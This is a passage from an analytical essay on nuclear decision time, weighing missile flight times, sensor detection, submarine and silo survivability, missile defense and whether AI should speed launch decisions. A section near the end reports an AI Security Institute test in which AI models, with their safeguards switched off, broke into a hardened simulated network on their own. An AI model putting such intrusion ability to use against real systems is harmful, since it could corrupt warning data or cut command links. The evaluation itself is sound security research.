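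Experimental evidence is more mixed. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. How far people relied on the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly tested.

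The participants were ordinary adults looking at pictures, and they faced no consequences for mistakes, so the effect may differ in size in a command post. But the shape of the curve suggests that serious training could reduce the problem and that a short course might make it worse. Presidents are a harder case than warning officers because they rarely rehearse and an aide would probably describe the system to them as "highly tested."

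Opaque outputs are harder to check. Lin points out that people generally cannot follow the internal workings of a machine-learning system and have to infer its reasoning. Mishra and Reiner partly answer this concern by noting that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they could inspect and predict, such as programs that follow fixed rules. But those systems are worse than newer methods at recognizing complex patterns, which is the reason for wanting AI.

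More information can also leave a leader worse informed. Slovic and Lin argue that warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than anyone can absorb them, and that even accurate facts can mislead. In their hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official interprets this as possible preparation. They propose institutional safeguards to protect leaders from their own worst impulses, which better data alone would not remove.

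Supporters can answer that all of this was true before AI, since a president with a half-minute briefing already depends on someone else's judgment. That is a fair reply to critics who compare AI-informed decisions with ideal ones. Software could help if its designers made it show evidence that an attack is not under way as prominently as evidence that one is, though this would not help a president who has no time to look at either.

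### Where the saved minutes would go

The argument about time holds only if the leader gets the minutes that software saves, which depends on procedure. Warning crews have lost their posts for taking eight minutes instead of three to make an assessment. If software made one minute normal, an officer who took three might seem just as slow.

Targeting in the war with Iran is the nearest recent comparison. Agahi writes that AI greatly reduced the time the American military took to analyze intelligence and identify targets. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them. If Agahi is right, the military did not use the time it saved to check that intelligence properly.

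The comparison is limited because a president facing a missile attack has only one decision to make. A targeting staff has a queue of targets, so faster work can lead to more strikes instead of more careful ones. Pressure on nuclear procedures would come mainly from planners who want to launch silo missiles with more time to spare or to have the president's decision before the command links fail. Those planners could use up the saved minutes by setting an earlier deadline.

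Some delay is also useful in itself. A panelist at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that responding slowly can calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human channels make governments act with more restraint. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy leans towards speed, calling for an "AI-first" force and using the language of a race. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a paper for a British conference, argues that decision-support software may push leaders towards aggression, partly by speeding up decisions to use force.

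A government could require that the minutes software saves be used for deliberation. It could keep three minutes for assessment even when software needs one, and use the other two for a second crew to assess the raw data without seeing the program's answer. It could also require more than satellite data to start the president's conference, however good the software became. Neither rule would get silo missiles launched sooner, so both would be hard to keep in a crisis if the country relied on launching them quickly, but a country that could still retaliate after absorbing an attack would lose nothing by following them.

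## Have new weapons shortened the time to decide?

Lowther and McGiffin claim that time is running out, citing flight times of about 30 minutes for an ICBM, 15 for a submarine-launched missile and six for a hypersonic cruise missile. Each figure is plausible, but the missiles cover very different distances. The ICBM travels between continents, while the cruise missile starts within about 1,000 kilometers of its target. Much of the drop from 30 minutes to six comes from launching closer to the target, which submarines could already do during the Cold War.

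A new weapon can make a president's decision harder by arriving sooner. It can also fly too low for ground radars to detect until late in its flight, which delays confirmation of the attack, or change course, so that nobody knows what it will hit. Only the first of these shortens the flight, although people often describe all three as a loss of time.

### The same distance by four routes

Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, calculated how long an attack on Washington would take from Vypolzovo, the closest Russian ICBM field, 7,500 kilometers away. On the usual path, which needs the least energy, the missile climbs to about 1,370 kilometers and lands after 30 minutes. A 10,000-kilometer flight takes about 35 minutes, according to *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026).

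The same missile could fly a flatter "depressed" path, rising to only 300 kilometers, and arrive in 21 minutes. It would have to reach a higher speed, so it could carry only 80 percent as much payload. A warhead sent into a low orbit at 120 kilometers and then braked to fall on Washington would take about 18.5 minutes. The payload would fall to 45 percent, including the braking rocket.

A hypersonic glide vehicle starts on a similar rocket but soon reenters the atmosphere and glides the rest of the way. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) simulated one based on an experimental American glider, the HTV-2, using a lift-to-drag ratio that *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (Acton, 2015) had estimated from test flights. The simulated glider covers 3,100 kilometers in the first 10.1 minutes after launch, then starts to glide at 6.1 kilometers per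 second. Air resistance slows it from there, and the 2021 paper's equations imply an average of about 5.4 kilometers per second over the remaining 4,400 kilometers to Washington, so the whole flight takes about 24 minutes.

The glider therefore arrives about six minutes before an ICBM on the usual path and three minutes after one on a depressed path. Tracy and Wright find the same order and describe the glider's lead over the usual path as modest. O'Brien's claim that gliders are slower than ICBMs and give the president more warning is right only for the depressed path. But Wright and Fetter know of no Russian or Chinese test of a long-range missile on a depressed path, whereas Russia has reportedly deployed a glider. Losing six minutes may matter, but it is far from eliminating the time to decide.

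### What radars and satellites see

Late detection by radar is a bigger change. An ICBM on the usual path climbs so high that radars can detect it from 4,000 to 5,000 kilometers away, about 20 minutes before it lands. A warhead orbiting at an altitude of 120 kilometers stays below the horizon until it is perhaps 1,000 kilometers away. A glider flies lower still, so radars can see it only within a few hundred kilometers, which at its speed near the end of the flight is a minute or two before impact. Scientific American's *The Physics and Hype of Hypersonic Weapons* cites this late detection as a reason gliders are hard to intercept.

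Infrared satellites look down from space, so the horizon matters much less. They can detect the launch, because a long-range glider needs a rocket as large as an ICBM's, and they can also detect the glider, because friction with the air heats its surface to well over 1,000 degrees Celsius. Tracy and Wright compared the infrared radiation from gliders with the sensitivity of American satellites. The older type, first deployed in the 1970s, could follow a glider that started at six kilometers per second for the first 19 minutes of its glide. The glide on the flight to Washington lasts only about 14 minutes, so even those satellites could follow it to the end. The newer type should be able to follow gliders on almost any flight, but its sensitivity is secret, so the calculation relies on a published estimate.

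A glider's target remains uncertain for longer because the glider can turn during flight. Even if the newer satellites lost track of it only near the end of a very long flight, it could still travel up to 400 kilometers forward or 200 to the side, which covers an area about the size of Pennsylvania. But a president would know early that missiles were coming, roughly how many, and which country had launched them.

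Late radar detection matters because, according to Wright and Fetter, the United States may launch its silo missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. If the radars first detected a glider two minutes before impact, the missiles could not launch in time, since they need about five minutes after the order. A radar farther north might detect the glider sooner, but a glider can steer around radars.

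Software would not solve this problem. To launch in time, it would have to rely on the satellites alone, and a president could do the same and still have many minutes to think. The problem is also smaller in a large attack on the silos, because most of the hundreds of warheads would probably arrive on ordinary ICBMs, which radars detect early.

### Launching from close in

Launching from nearer the target is the most direct way to shorten a missile's flight. In March 2005 the United States tested a Trident II submarine missile on a depressed trajectory, and it reportedly covered 2,200 kilometers in 11 to 12 minutes. But a Russian submarine that came this close to the American coast would be easier for antisubmarine forces to find.

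Hypersonic cruise missiles use an engine throughout their flight and travel at Mach 5 or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025). Russia's Zircon is the best-known example, and European Security & Defence (2025) says Russia reportedly used it against Ukraine in February 2024. DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft* gives it a range of 1,000 kilometers and a test speed of perhaps 9,878 kilometers per hour. At that speed it would cover its full range in six minutes, the same figure Lowther and McGiffin quoted. At Mach 5 it would take almost ten minutes.

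Hypersonic cruise missiles are fast only compared with other cruise missiles. In *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, Wright and Tracy (2024) modeled one based on the X-51A, an American test vehicle, and found that it takes longer to cover a given distance than either a glider or a maneuvering ballistic warhead. If a Zircon could fly from Vypolzovo to Washington at its test speed, it would need about 46 minutes. To reach Washington in six minutes, it would have to be launched from a ship or submarine within 1,000 kilometers of the city.

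Much of the enthusiasm for hypersonic weapons also concerns conventional war. The Atlantic Council's *A vision for US hypersonic weapons* (2025) argues that speed gives targets less time to evade or defend themselves. That matters to a ship's crew that expected a slower cruise missile, but it is little evidence that a president who already faces ballistic missiles would have less time to decide.

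Stealthy subsonic cruise missiles are the slowest of these weapons, and may give the least warning. At a typical 900 kilometers per hour, one launched 1,000 kilometers away would fly for more than an hour. But its launch is hard to detect, and it can fly low and take an indirect route to avoid radar. The United States tried to detect such missiles with radar balloons, in a program called JLENS that O'Brien calls "ill-fated," and it keeps interceptors around Washington. Russia's nuclear-powered Burevestnik probably flies like an ordinary cruise missile with a much longer range, according to *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026). At 900 kilometers per hour, it would take about 11 hours to travel 10,000 kilometers.

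| Weapon | Distance | Average speed | Flight time | Satellite detection | Ground radar detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM, usual path | 7,500 km | 4.2 km/s | 30 min | At launch | About 20 min before impact |
| Glide vehicle | 7,500 km | 5.2 km/s | 24 min | At launch and for most or all of the glide | Last minute or two |
| ICBM, depressed path | 7,500 km | 6.0 km/s | 21 min | At launch | Later than on the usual path |
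| Warhead in low orbit | 7,500 km | 6.8 km/s | 18.5 min | At launch and on braking | Less than 10 min before impact |
| Submarine missile, depressed path | 2,200 km | 3.2 km/s | 11–12 min | At launch | Depends on launch position |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | 1,000 km | 1.7–2.7 km/s | 6–10 min | Probably at launch | Late |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 1,000 km | 0.25 km/s | 67 min | Possibly never | Late, or never |

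### India, Pakistan and other close rivals

Some countries have never had half an hour. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 690 kilometers apart. For such short distances, the unpowered flight of a ballistic missile on its most efficient path lasts roughly

**flight time = √(2 × distance ÷ g)**

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. The result is a little over six minutes, or about seven with the time the engine burns. Between Pyongyang and Seoul, about 195 kilometers apart, the unpowered part would last less than three and a half minutes.

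Seven minutes is too short for a launch on warning under American procedures, even if the decision takes no time. If the first data arrive after three minutes and a launch takes five, the American missiles leave a minute too late. Software could make such a launch possible only if the sensors and launch procedures were also much faster.

India and Pakistan keep most of their land-based missiles on mobile launchers, which can scatter and hide. This protects the missiles without requiring leaders to decide within minutes whether to launch them, but it creates pressure earlier. Leaders who fear a surprise attack may disperse their weapons at the start of a crisis, and the other side may take this as preparation to strike. Fearful leaders may also be tempted to give field commanders advance authority to launch.

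Radar cannot show whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fired conventionally armed missiles at each other for several days, and neither used nuclear weapons in response. This is mild evidence that leaders with almost no warning can wait until missiles land before deciding how to respond, though neither country faced an attack large enough to threaten its whole arsenal.

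Soviet leaders faced a similar loss of decision time in the 1980s, when the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The missiles had a range of about 1,800 kilometers and could reach Soviet targets in roughly ten minutes. The National Security Archive cites a 1983 New York Times article headlined "Pershings Stir Accidental War Fears." Removing the missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles restored more decision time than any faster procedure could have saved.

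### Weapons in orbit

A fractional orbital bombardment system is a weapon that enters orbit but comes down before completing a full circle. The Soviet Union declared one operational in 1968 and began dismantling it in 1982. Nobody has deployed one since, but in 2021 China tested a vehicle that reportedly circled the Earth before gliding down toward a target. A country would probably want such a weapon today mainly because it can fly below current American long-range missile defenses.

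If the United States recognizes the launch as an attack, a weapon of this kind cuts the time between alerting the president and the explosion from about 20 minutes to about 10. In Wright and Fetter's 20-minute timeline, radars confirm the attack at minute 15, the weapon starts braking at minute 17, and its target becomes clear at minute 18. They conclude that the president would still have time to order retaliation. That seems right for submarines, which only need to receive the order, but less so for silo missiles. Five minutes would remain after radar confirmation, and launching the silo missiles takes five minutes, so the president would have no time to decide.

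The most serious case is an attack disguised as a satellite launch. China, Russia and the United States launched 303 space rockets in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. Warning crews normally identify these launches quickly and stop treating them as threats. Wright and Fetter worked out how Russia or China could copy the rocket and orbit of a recent satellite. A single rocket could carry at least ten warheads, enough to send two each to the White House, the Pentagon, the base of the president's aircraft, a bunker outside Washington and Strategic Command in Omaha. The United States would have 7.3 to 8.8 minutes between the first braking burn and the explosions. If the attacker launched two rockets hours apart, on orbits that pass more directly over the targets, that time would fall to 2.7 to 5.4 minutes.

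This is the best recent evidence that decision time could shrink drastically, but the attack would be hard to carry out. Governments usually announce space launches two or three days ahead, so a sudden launch in a crisis would look suspicious. An attacker could, however, announce a launch early and keep postponing it. The warheads would also absorb 1.6 to 2 times as much heat as on a normal flight, so an attacker might want to test them first, and the United States would probably notice the tests. Wright and Fetter think a leader would try this only if convinced that an American nuclear strike was coming.

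Speed would be most valuable here, but the evidence of an attack would be weakest. Software might send an order to submarines within three minutes, but only by treating a satellite firing its engine as the start of a nuclear war, and satellites routinely fire their engines to change orbit. Wright and Fetter instead suggest keeping a successor with launch authority somewhere safe during a crisis. They also propose banning the flight tests such a weapon would need and requiring strict advance notice of space launches.

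### Three and a half minutes in 1981

Such short warning times are not new. A 1976 US Air Force study estimated that the Soviet orbital weapon would give about three minutes' warning once it started to brake. In the Pentagon's 1981 study, attacks on the command system began 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface, too soon for any available procedure. According to the National Security Archive, that scenario assumed American forces were already on high alert. The alert did not help because the order would not reach them.

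During the Cold War, the Pentagon doubted for years that leaders could act in time, which contradicts Lowther and McGiffin's account that officials remained confident they could. *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr, 2012) describes a 1978 finding that a president in Washington could either command the forces until the attack killed him or try to escape, "but not both." Other studies found that high-altitude explosions could paralyze communications and cut the warning to seven minutes.

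The government's main answer was to strengthen the command system. President Carter had already raised new spending on it to $11.2 billion for 1982, and President Reagan budgeted more than $14.7 billion for it for 1983. Reagan made it the top priority of his nuclear program, though he listed it fourth when he announced the program. By 1981, 70 percent of Strategic Air Command's bombers had satellite communications. The Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (1981) explains that official thinking was moving away from relying only on prompt, large-scale retaliation, so communication links had to last longer than it took to send one quick order.

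How well this worked is uncertain. President and the Bomb's *A Historical Study of Strategic Connectivity* summarizes a Joint Chiefs of Staff history that concluded in 1982 that much remained to be done. According to the Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, the most credible assessment by the mid-1980s was that the command system would ensure devastating retaliation, although the response might be less coherent after a surprise attack. Blair was more pessimistic. Burr asks whether American studies exaggerated the danger, since Soviet submarines in the Atlantic were vulnerable to American antisubmarine forces. But if the danger was real, the United States accepted it for years without letting software order retaliation.

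### Attacks without warning

An attacker may be able to shorten the time to decide by disabling the sensors, without needing a faster missile. A Pentagon study early in the Reagan administration found the warning system vulnerable to electronic warfare, sabotage, physical attack and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. In the 1960s, before the United States had warning satellites, its radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of an ICBM. Today's radars would give about 20. Without the satellites, the president would lose around ten minutes of warning and the independent check that the launch rule requires.

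DIACC warns that hypersonic and space weapons may leave leaders unable to count on being warned of an attack or on their forces surviving it. If no warning comes, deciding faster cannot help unless software treats the loss of sensor data as an attack. O'Brien warned that treating it this way could start a war by mistake.

The first explosion would be a warning. If other incoming weapons were still a few minutes away and some communication links still worked, software could send an order before the links failed. An officer authorized in advance could do the same, perhaps a little later. Either order would be useful only if some of the attacked country's weapons had survived to carry it out.

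## Could an adversary destroy the means of retaliation?

A country can wait out an attack only if enough of its weapons survive, along with a way to send them orders. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that this was becoming harder to guarantee. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of their article, lists three ways to protect a nuclear force: harden it, hide it, or build so much of it that some will survive. Lieber and Press think accurate missiles have undermined hardening and better sensors are undermining concealment, while arsenals are much smaller than during the Cold War.

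Critics of Lieber and Press rarely deny that missiles and sensors have improved. They doubt that an attacker could be sure of finding every weapon, or that the other side would do nothing in the meantime. Even if Lieber and Press are right, retaliation does not necessarily have to be faster, because a government worried about its forces could also buy decoys, quieter submarines, more missile trucks or spare radio links. Which of these would help depends on how the attacker plans to destroy the force.

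### Silos and accurate missiles

Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. Press's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* gives two Minuteman III warheads a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and about a 96 percent chance now.

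Planners used to stop at two warheads per silo because of fratricide, a problem that Press thinks better accuracy has greatly reduced. If two warheads destroy a silo 96 percent of the time, and each hits or misses independently, a single warhead would destroy it 80 percent of the time and three would destroy it more than 99 percent of the time. An attack on 400 silos with two warheads per silo would leave about 16 missiles, and a third warhead per silo would reduce that to about three.

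These figures describe American weapons. In Montoya and Kemp's simulation of a Russian attack, about 102 of the 400 American silo missiles survived even when Russia fired every ballistic missile it had deployed. But if Russian missiles became as accurate as Press says American ones are, Russia could aim three warheads at every silo and still have about 400 warheads left on its other missiles. The United States would then have to expect to lose its silo missiles unless it launched them before they were hit, but its submarines could still deliver more than 500 warheads.

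Estimates of this kind have been wrong before. In the 1970s the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, assess Soviet missiles independently. According to von Hippel, the panel leaned towards worst-case assumptions about the missiles' accuracy and skewed the CIA's later estimates in the same direction. That helps explain why fears for the Minuteman silos were exaggerated.

A fast launch saves silo missiles if someone detects the attack in time, but this may become less reliable. Halving a warhead's typical miss distance lets an attacker destroy the same silo with one-eighth of the explosive power, and Press expects conventional weapons to be able to destroy many silos soon. If those weapons were stealthy cruise missiles, the defender might get no warning before they hit.

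### The argument over hidden weapons

Hidden weapons are the harder case for Lieber and Press, because an attacker must find them before accuracy matters. Press points to drones that circle outside a country's airspace, radar satellites that track moving vehicles, and ground sensors that pick up the sound or vibration of a passing truck. AI then sorts the data and looks for faint patterns that a person would miss.

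In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who has long written about nuclear command, goes further. He says AI combined with hacked phones, computer vision, drones and space sensors can now track moving targets that nobody could reliably track until recently, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to car insurers' phone apps, which can tell from driving habits whether a parent or a teenager is driving. The comparison has a weakness, because drivers install the app to get a discount, while a submarine crew has every reason not to transmit its position.

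Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes the fullest opposing case in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Lin's *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), Geist has two reasons for doubting that more data will reveal hidden forces. First, faulty sensors or enemy deception may make the data wrong, and deciding which data to distrust requires a theory that the data cannot supply. Second, many different situations could produce the same sensor readings, and the computing needed to identify the true one can grow too fast for any computer to keep up.

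The point about computing is the weaker of the two. Lin notes that it applies to the worst possible case, and that an approximate answer often takes far less work. An attacker needs only the positions of a few boats, not a perfect picture of the ocean. Deception is harder to overcome. Geist expects AI to help the side that is hiding, through "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes these as combining deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. The hider also knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test its deceptions against them in advance.

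Press answers that early AI programs were easy to fool, but that machine learning is best at finding subtle patterns in noise and will improve with more data. He adds that even those who doubt AI's powers concede that the people running nuclear forces will be less confident that those forces would survive. This matters for decision time because a defender may feel pressure to launch early if it merely suspects that an attacker can find all its forces, even though the attacker would have to be nearly sure of finding them all before it dared to strike.

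### What it takes to find a submarine

Submarines carry most of the American warheads that would survive an attack, so much of the dispute is about them. In a November 2025 interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained how AI might find them. Software could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors that react to a steel hull, and satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's faint wake on the surface. Underwater drones could patrol continuously and add their own readings.

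Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic waves, which leaves sound as the main way to detect a submarine at any distance. Suppose a missile submarine can hide anywhere in 25 million square kilometers of ocean, and a sensor on the seabed can hear it from five kilometers away. Each sensor covers about 79 square kilometers, so the number needed is

**sensors = ocean area ÷ (π × detection range²) = 25,000,000 ÷ 79 ≈ 318,000**

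The true number of sensors would be higher, since their circles of coverage have to overlap to leave no gaps. If each sensor gave one false alarm a year, the attacker would have about 870 a day to investigate. AI could help a great deal with the false alarms, but the attacker would still have to install the sensors.

The number of sensors needed depends heavily on their range. If better software doubled the distance at which a sensor could recognize a submarine, the attacker would need about 80,000. If a quieter submarine halved the distance instead, the attacker would need about 1.3 million. A modest improvement in quietness can therefore offset a very large investment in sensors.

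Detecting a submarine once is not enough to destroy it with a missile, because it keeps moving. The next table assumes that the submarine travels at 10 kilometers per hour in an unknown direction and, purely for illustration, that a nuclear warhead would sink it if it exploded within two kilometers.

| Time from last detection to explosion | Area where the boat could be | Warheads needed, at minimum |
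|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 79 km² | 7 |
| 1 hour | 314 km² | 25 |
| 6 hours | 11,300 km² | 900 |
| 24 hours | 181,000 km² | 14,400 |

To "find" a submarine, an attacker must therefore know its location almost continuously, and must do this for every boat at once. If eight American submarines were at sea and the attacker had a 90 percent chance of keeping track of each, it would have only a 43 percent chance of tracking all eight, and a single boat that escaped would carry about 90 warheads. This calculation assumes the chances are independent. They would not be if a breakthrough in sensors exposed the whole fleet together, and that possibility should worry the Navy most.

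An attacker could avoid having to search for submarines by following each one from port. Lieber and Press point out that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy attributes this success partly to Soviet submarines being louder and partly to geography. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic, while American submarines have direct access to two oceans. Russian and Chinese submarines now usually stay closer to home, where the search area is smaller but their own forces can protect them and sabotage an enemy's sensors.

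A faster decision would hardly help a submarine that an enemy is trailing. A torpedo moving at 90 kilometers per hour covers five kilometers in a little over three minutes, while a submarine needs about fifteen minutes to launch its missiles after the president's order. Even if software gave the order as soon as the torpedo was fired, the submarine would be lost before it could launch. To use those missiles, the country would have to launch them before anyone attacked the submarine, which would mean starting the nuclear war or responding to an attack somewhere else. Quieter submarines, decoys that play recordings of a submarine, and escorts that drive off the pursuer would all protect the missiles better than a faster decision.

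Specialists disagree mainly about how long retaliatory forces can stay hidden. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike workable by the mid-2030s. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think the prospect of superintelligent AI could create temporary opportunities for a disarming strike.

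Stefanick's forecast relies on the hider having time to respond, but an algorithm can improve in weeks, while a new submarine takes years to build. An attacker that needs hundreds of thousands of new sensors, however, has to build them and place them in the sea, which would take time and be hard to hide. A sudden loss of concealment is most plausible if existing sensors record some trace of submarines that nobody has yet learned to recognize. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out because the recordings and the submarines' noise levels are secret.

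### Missiles on trucks

Missile trucks are easier to see than submarines, but they can hide under netting, in tunnels and beneath bridges. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think the United States would do better today because it has radar satellites and drones and can pass data quickly to commanders. AI might also learn the crews' routines, such as which roads they prefer and when they stop for fuel.

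Missiles have trouble hitting a target that moves after launch. A truck driving at 40 kilometers per hour could be 20 kilometers away by the time a missile landed after a half-hour flight. The attacker could send the missile a new position in flight, but Press says American nuclear weapons generally don't rely on outside signals, because an enemy could falsify them or use the receiver to hack the weapon. One nuclear expert told Press that if America's enemies allowed such updates, "we'd be in there in a minute." A drone that follows the truck and attacks it avoids this problem, but the drone has to survive in enemy airspace.

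When a warning comes, driving a mobile missile away is usually more useful than launching it. Either would save the missile, but the truck can turn around if the warning proves false. Decoys also help. If a country has 50 launchers and 150 convincing decoys, an attacker that wants to aim two warheads at every apparent launcher will need 400 warheads instead of 100. Varying the crews' routines would cost less than decoys and make the attacker's records of past movements less useful.

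### Missile defense and Golden Dome

An attacker that cannot destroy every weapon might hope to shoot down the few that remain. A missile defense able to stop 100 warheads would make little difference against the nearly 1,600 on Russia's ballistic missiles, but if a first strike had left only 150, it would stop two-thirds of them. Press thinks recent American radars make this more plausible, though he does not expect the defenses to be impenetrable. The newest ship radars are 35 times as sensitive as their predecessors, so a few ships might protect an area the size of the United States.

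Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, is further from that point than President Trump's original order suggests. The January 2025 order called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said it would give priority to "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon wants to finish the first stage by 2028, mostly by connecting equipment it already has. A second stage, due by 2035, depends on newer technology such as directed energy.

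The most ambitious part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit. In August Guetlein announced that twelve contractors had passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. To pass the flight tests, a company must show that it can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. That is much easier than hitting a missile that someone is trying to protect.

Money may be a bigger obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a shield meeting the full order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein says his program will cost $185 billion over 10. The two figures probably describe different shields. Senator Angus King concluded from the estimates that nationwide coverage was "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). Almost all of the $17.5 billion requested for the coming year depended on a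 special budget procedure that lets the majority party pass spending on its own. In November, Senate appropriators sharply cut the request in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*), and the Republican-led committee warned that relying on that procedure "threatens" the program.

For now, Golden Dome is little threat to Russian retaliation. North Korea has more to fear from it, and China might too if the second stage works. Launching early would help a country overwhelm a shield, because it would still have more of its missiles. But countries have overcome missile defenses before without rushing to launch. Lin recalls that they put several warheads on each missile and added decoys to confuse the interceptors. Both methods also work for missiles fired days after an attack.

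The American first stage may even reduce the pressure on a president to act quickly, as Ford hoped missile defenses would.

### Cyberattacks on warning and command

A hacker who reached the command system could prevent retaliation without destroying any weapons, by blocking the launch order or hiding a real attack from the warning crews. Winter-Levy adds that AI might find a navy's submarines without searching the sea, by breaking into the systems the navy uses to communicate with them.

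AI has recently become much better at breaking into computers. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in, unlike an easier network that a model first beat in April. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

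The models, both made by OpenAI, started on a computer connected to the network but had no login for it. They had to obtain the scrambled password of the chief administrator of the research systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168.

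The models were not given a method. They formed and tested hypotheses about the defenses, and built or repaired their own tools. But Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists conditions that made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI was watching the network for intruders, and a standard Windows protection was disabled. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

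A nuclear command network differs from the simulated one in important ways. The models began with a connection, whereas an attacker facing an isolated military system would first have to get software inside through a supplier, an update or an insider. Stealing an administrator's password is also far easier than stopping a launch order that can travel over several kinds of radio and cable to crews with paper codes and physical keys. But the simulated network did resemble many secret systems in running entirely on its owner's premises, which is unusual for a company. Military networks do have human defenders, though an intruder could begin months before a war and would not need to finish in 15 hours.

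The test is good evidence that careful security settings alone will not keep out the best models. It provides little evidence about whether those models could cut a president off from the submarines, since no public test has involved anything similar. Defenders can use AI too, as the Pentagon has begun to do.

A faster decision would be a poor defense against hackers. Software that orders retaliation would give them another target, and if they had already blocked the links, its order would not get through either. The demand for speed can also weaken security. Von Hippel quotes Blair as saying that the government officially waives the requirement for "bug-free" nuclear command systems so that presidents can have prompt launch options. Blair also warned that intruders could corrupt the warning data that a launch decision depends on. Waiting for an actual explosion avoids that risk.

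Spare links are more useful if they do not share the same weaknesses. If a country has five links and an attacker has an even chance of cutting each one independently, the chance that at least one survives is 97 percent. If all five run the same faulty software, that chance could fall to 50 percent. Some backups can be very simple. Lawfare notes that the first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment, and that missiles can still work with technology familiar to engineers in the 1950s.

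Command systems face physical attack as well as hacking. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* quotes Press as arguing that accurate missiles and better sensors have made these systems especially vulnerable to physical attack. Command posts are often fixed buildings, and there are fewer of them than silos.

### Small arsenals

The United States or Russia could lose 90 percent of its nuclear weapons and still have enough to destroy many cities, but a country with 30 missiles would be left with three. Suppose each of the 30 missiles carries one warhead, an attacker can find and destroy 90 percent of the missiles, and the attacker's defenses stop each surviving warhead 80 percent of the time. The table shows what the country could gain by changing its forces or its timing.

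| What the country does | Missiles left to fire | Warheads expected to arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, with no other changes | 3 | 0.6 | 49% |
| Hides better, so that the attacker finds 70% | 9 | 1.8 | 87% |
| Hides better and doubles the force to 60 | 18 | 3.6 | 98% |
| Launches all 30 before the attack lands | 30 | 6 | 99.9% |

Launching quickly helps a country with a small arsenal far more than it helps the United States. This is the strongest case for a quick launch, and perhaps for an automated one, because without it the country has only a roughly even chance of being able to retaliate, which is a much weaker threat. But the last row assumes that the country detects the attack in time. Many countries with small arsenals have rivals close by, and a missile from Pakistan could reach New Delhi in about seven minutes. An attack with conventional cruise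 missiles or drones might give no warning at all. The country could get almost the same result by hiding its missiles better and building more of them, and it wouldn't have to rely on an alarm.

Britain cannot use the last row in the same way, because its one submarine at sea is either hidden or not. If an enemy had a 90 percent chance of tracking each submarine, a second one at sea would raise the chance that at least one escaped from 10 to 19 percent. Making the single submarine quiet enough to halve the enemy's chance of tracking it would raise its chance of escaping to 55 percent.

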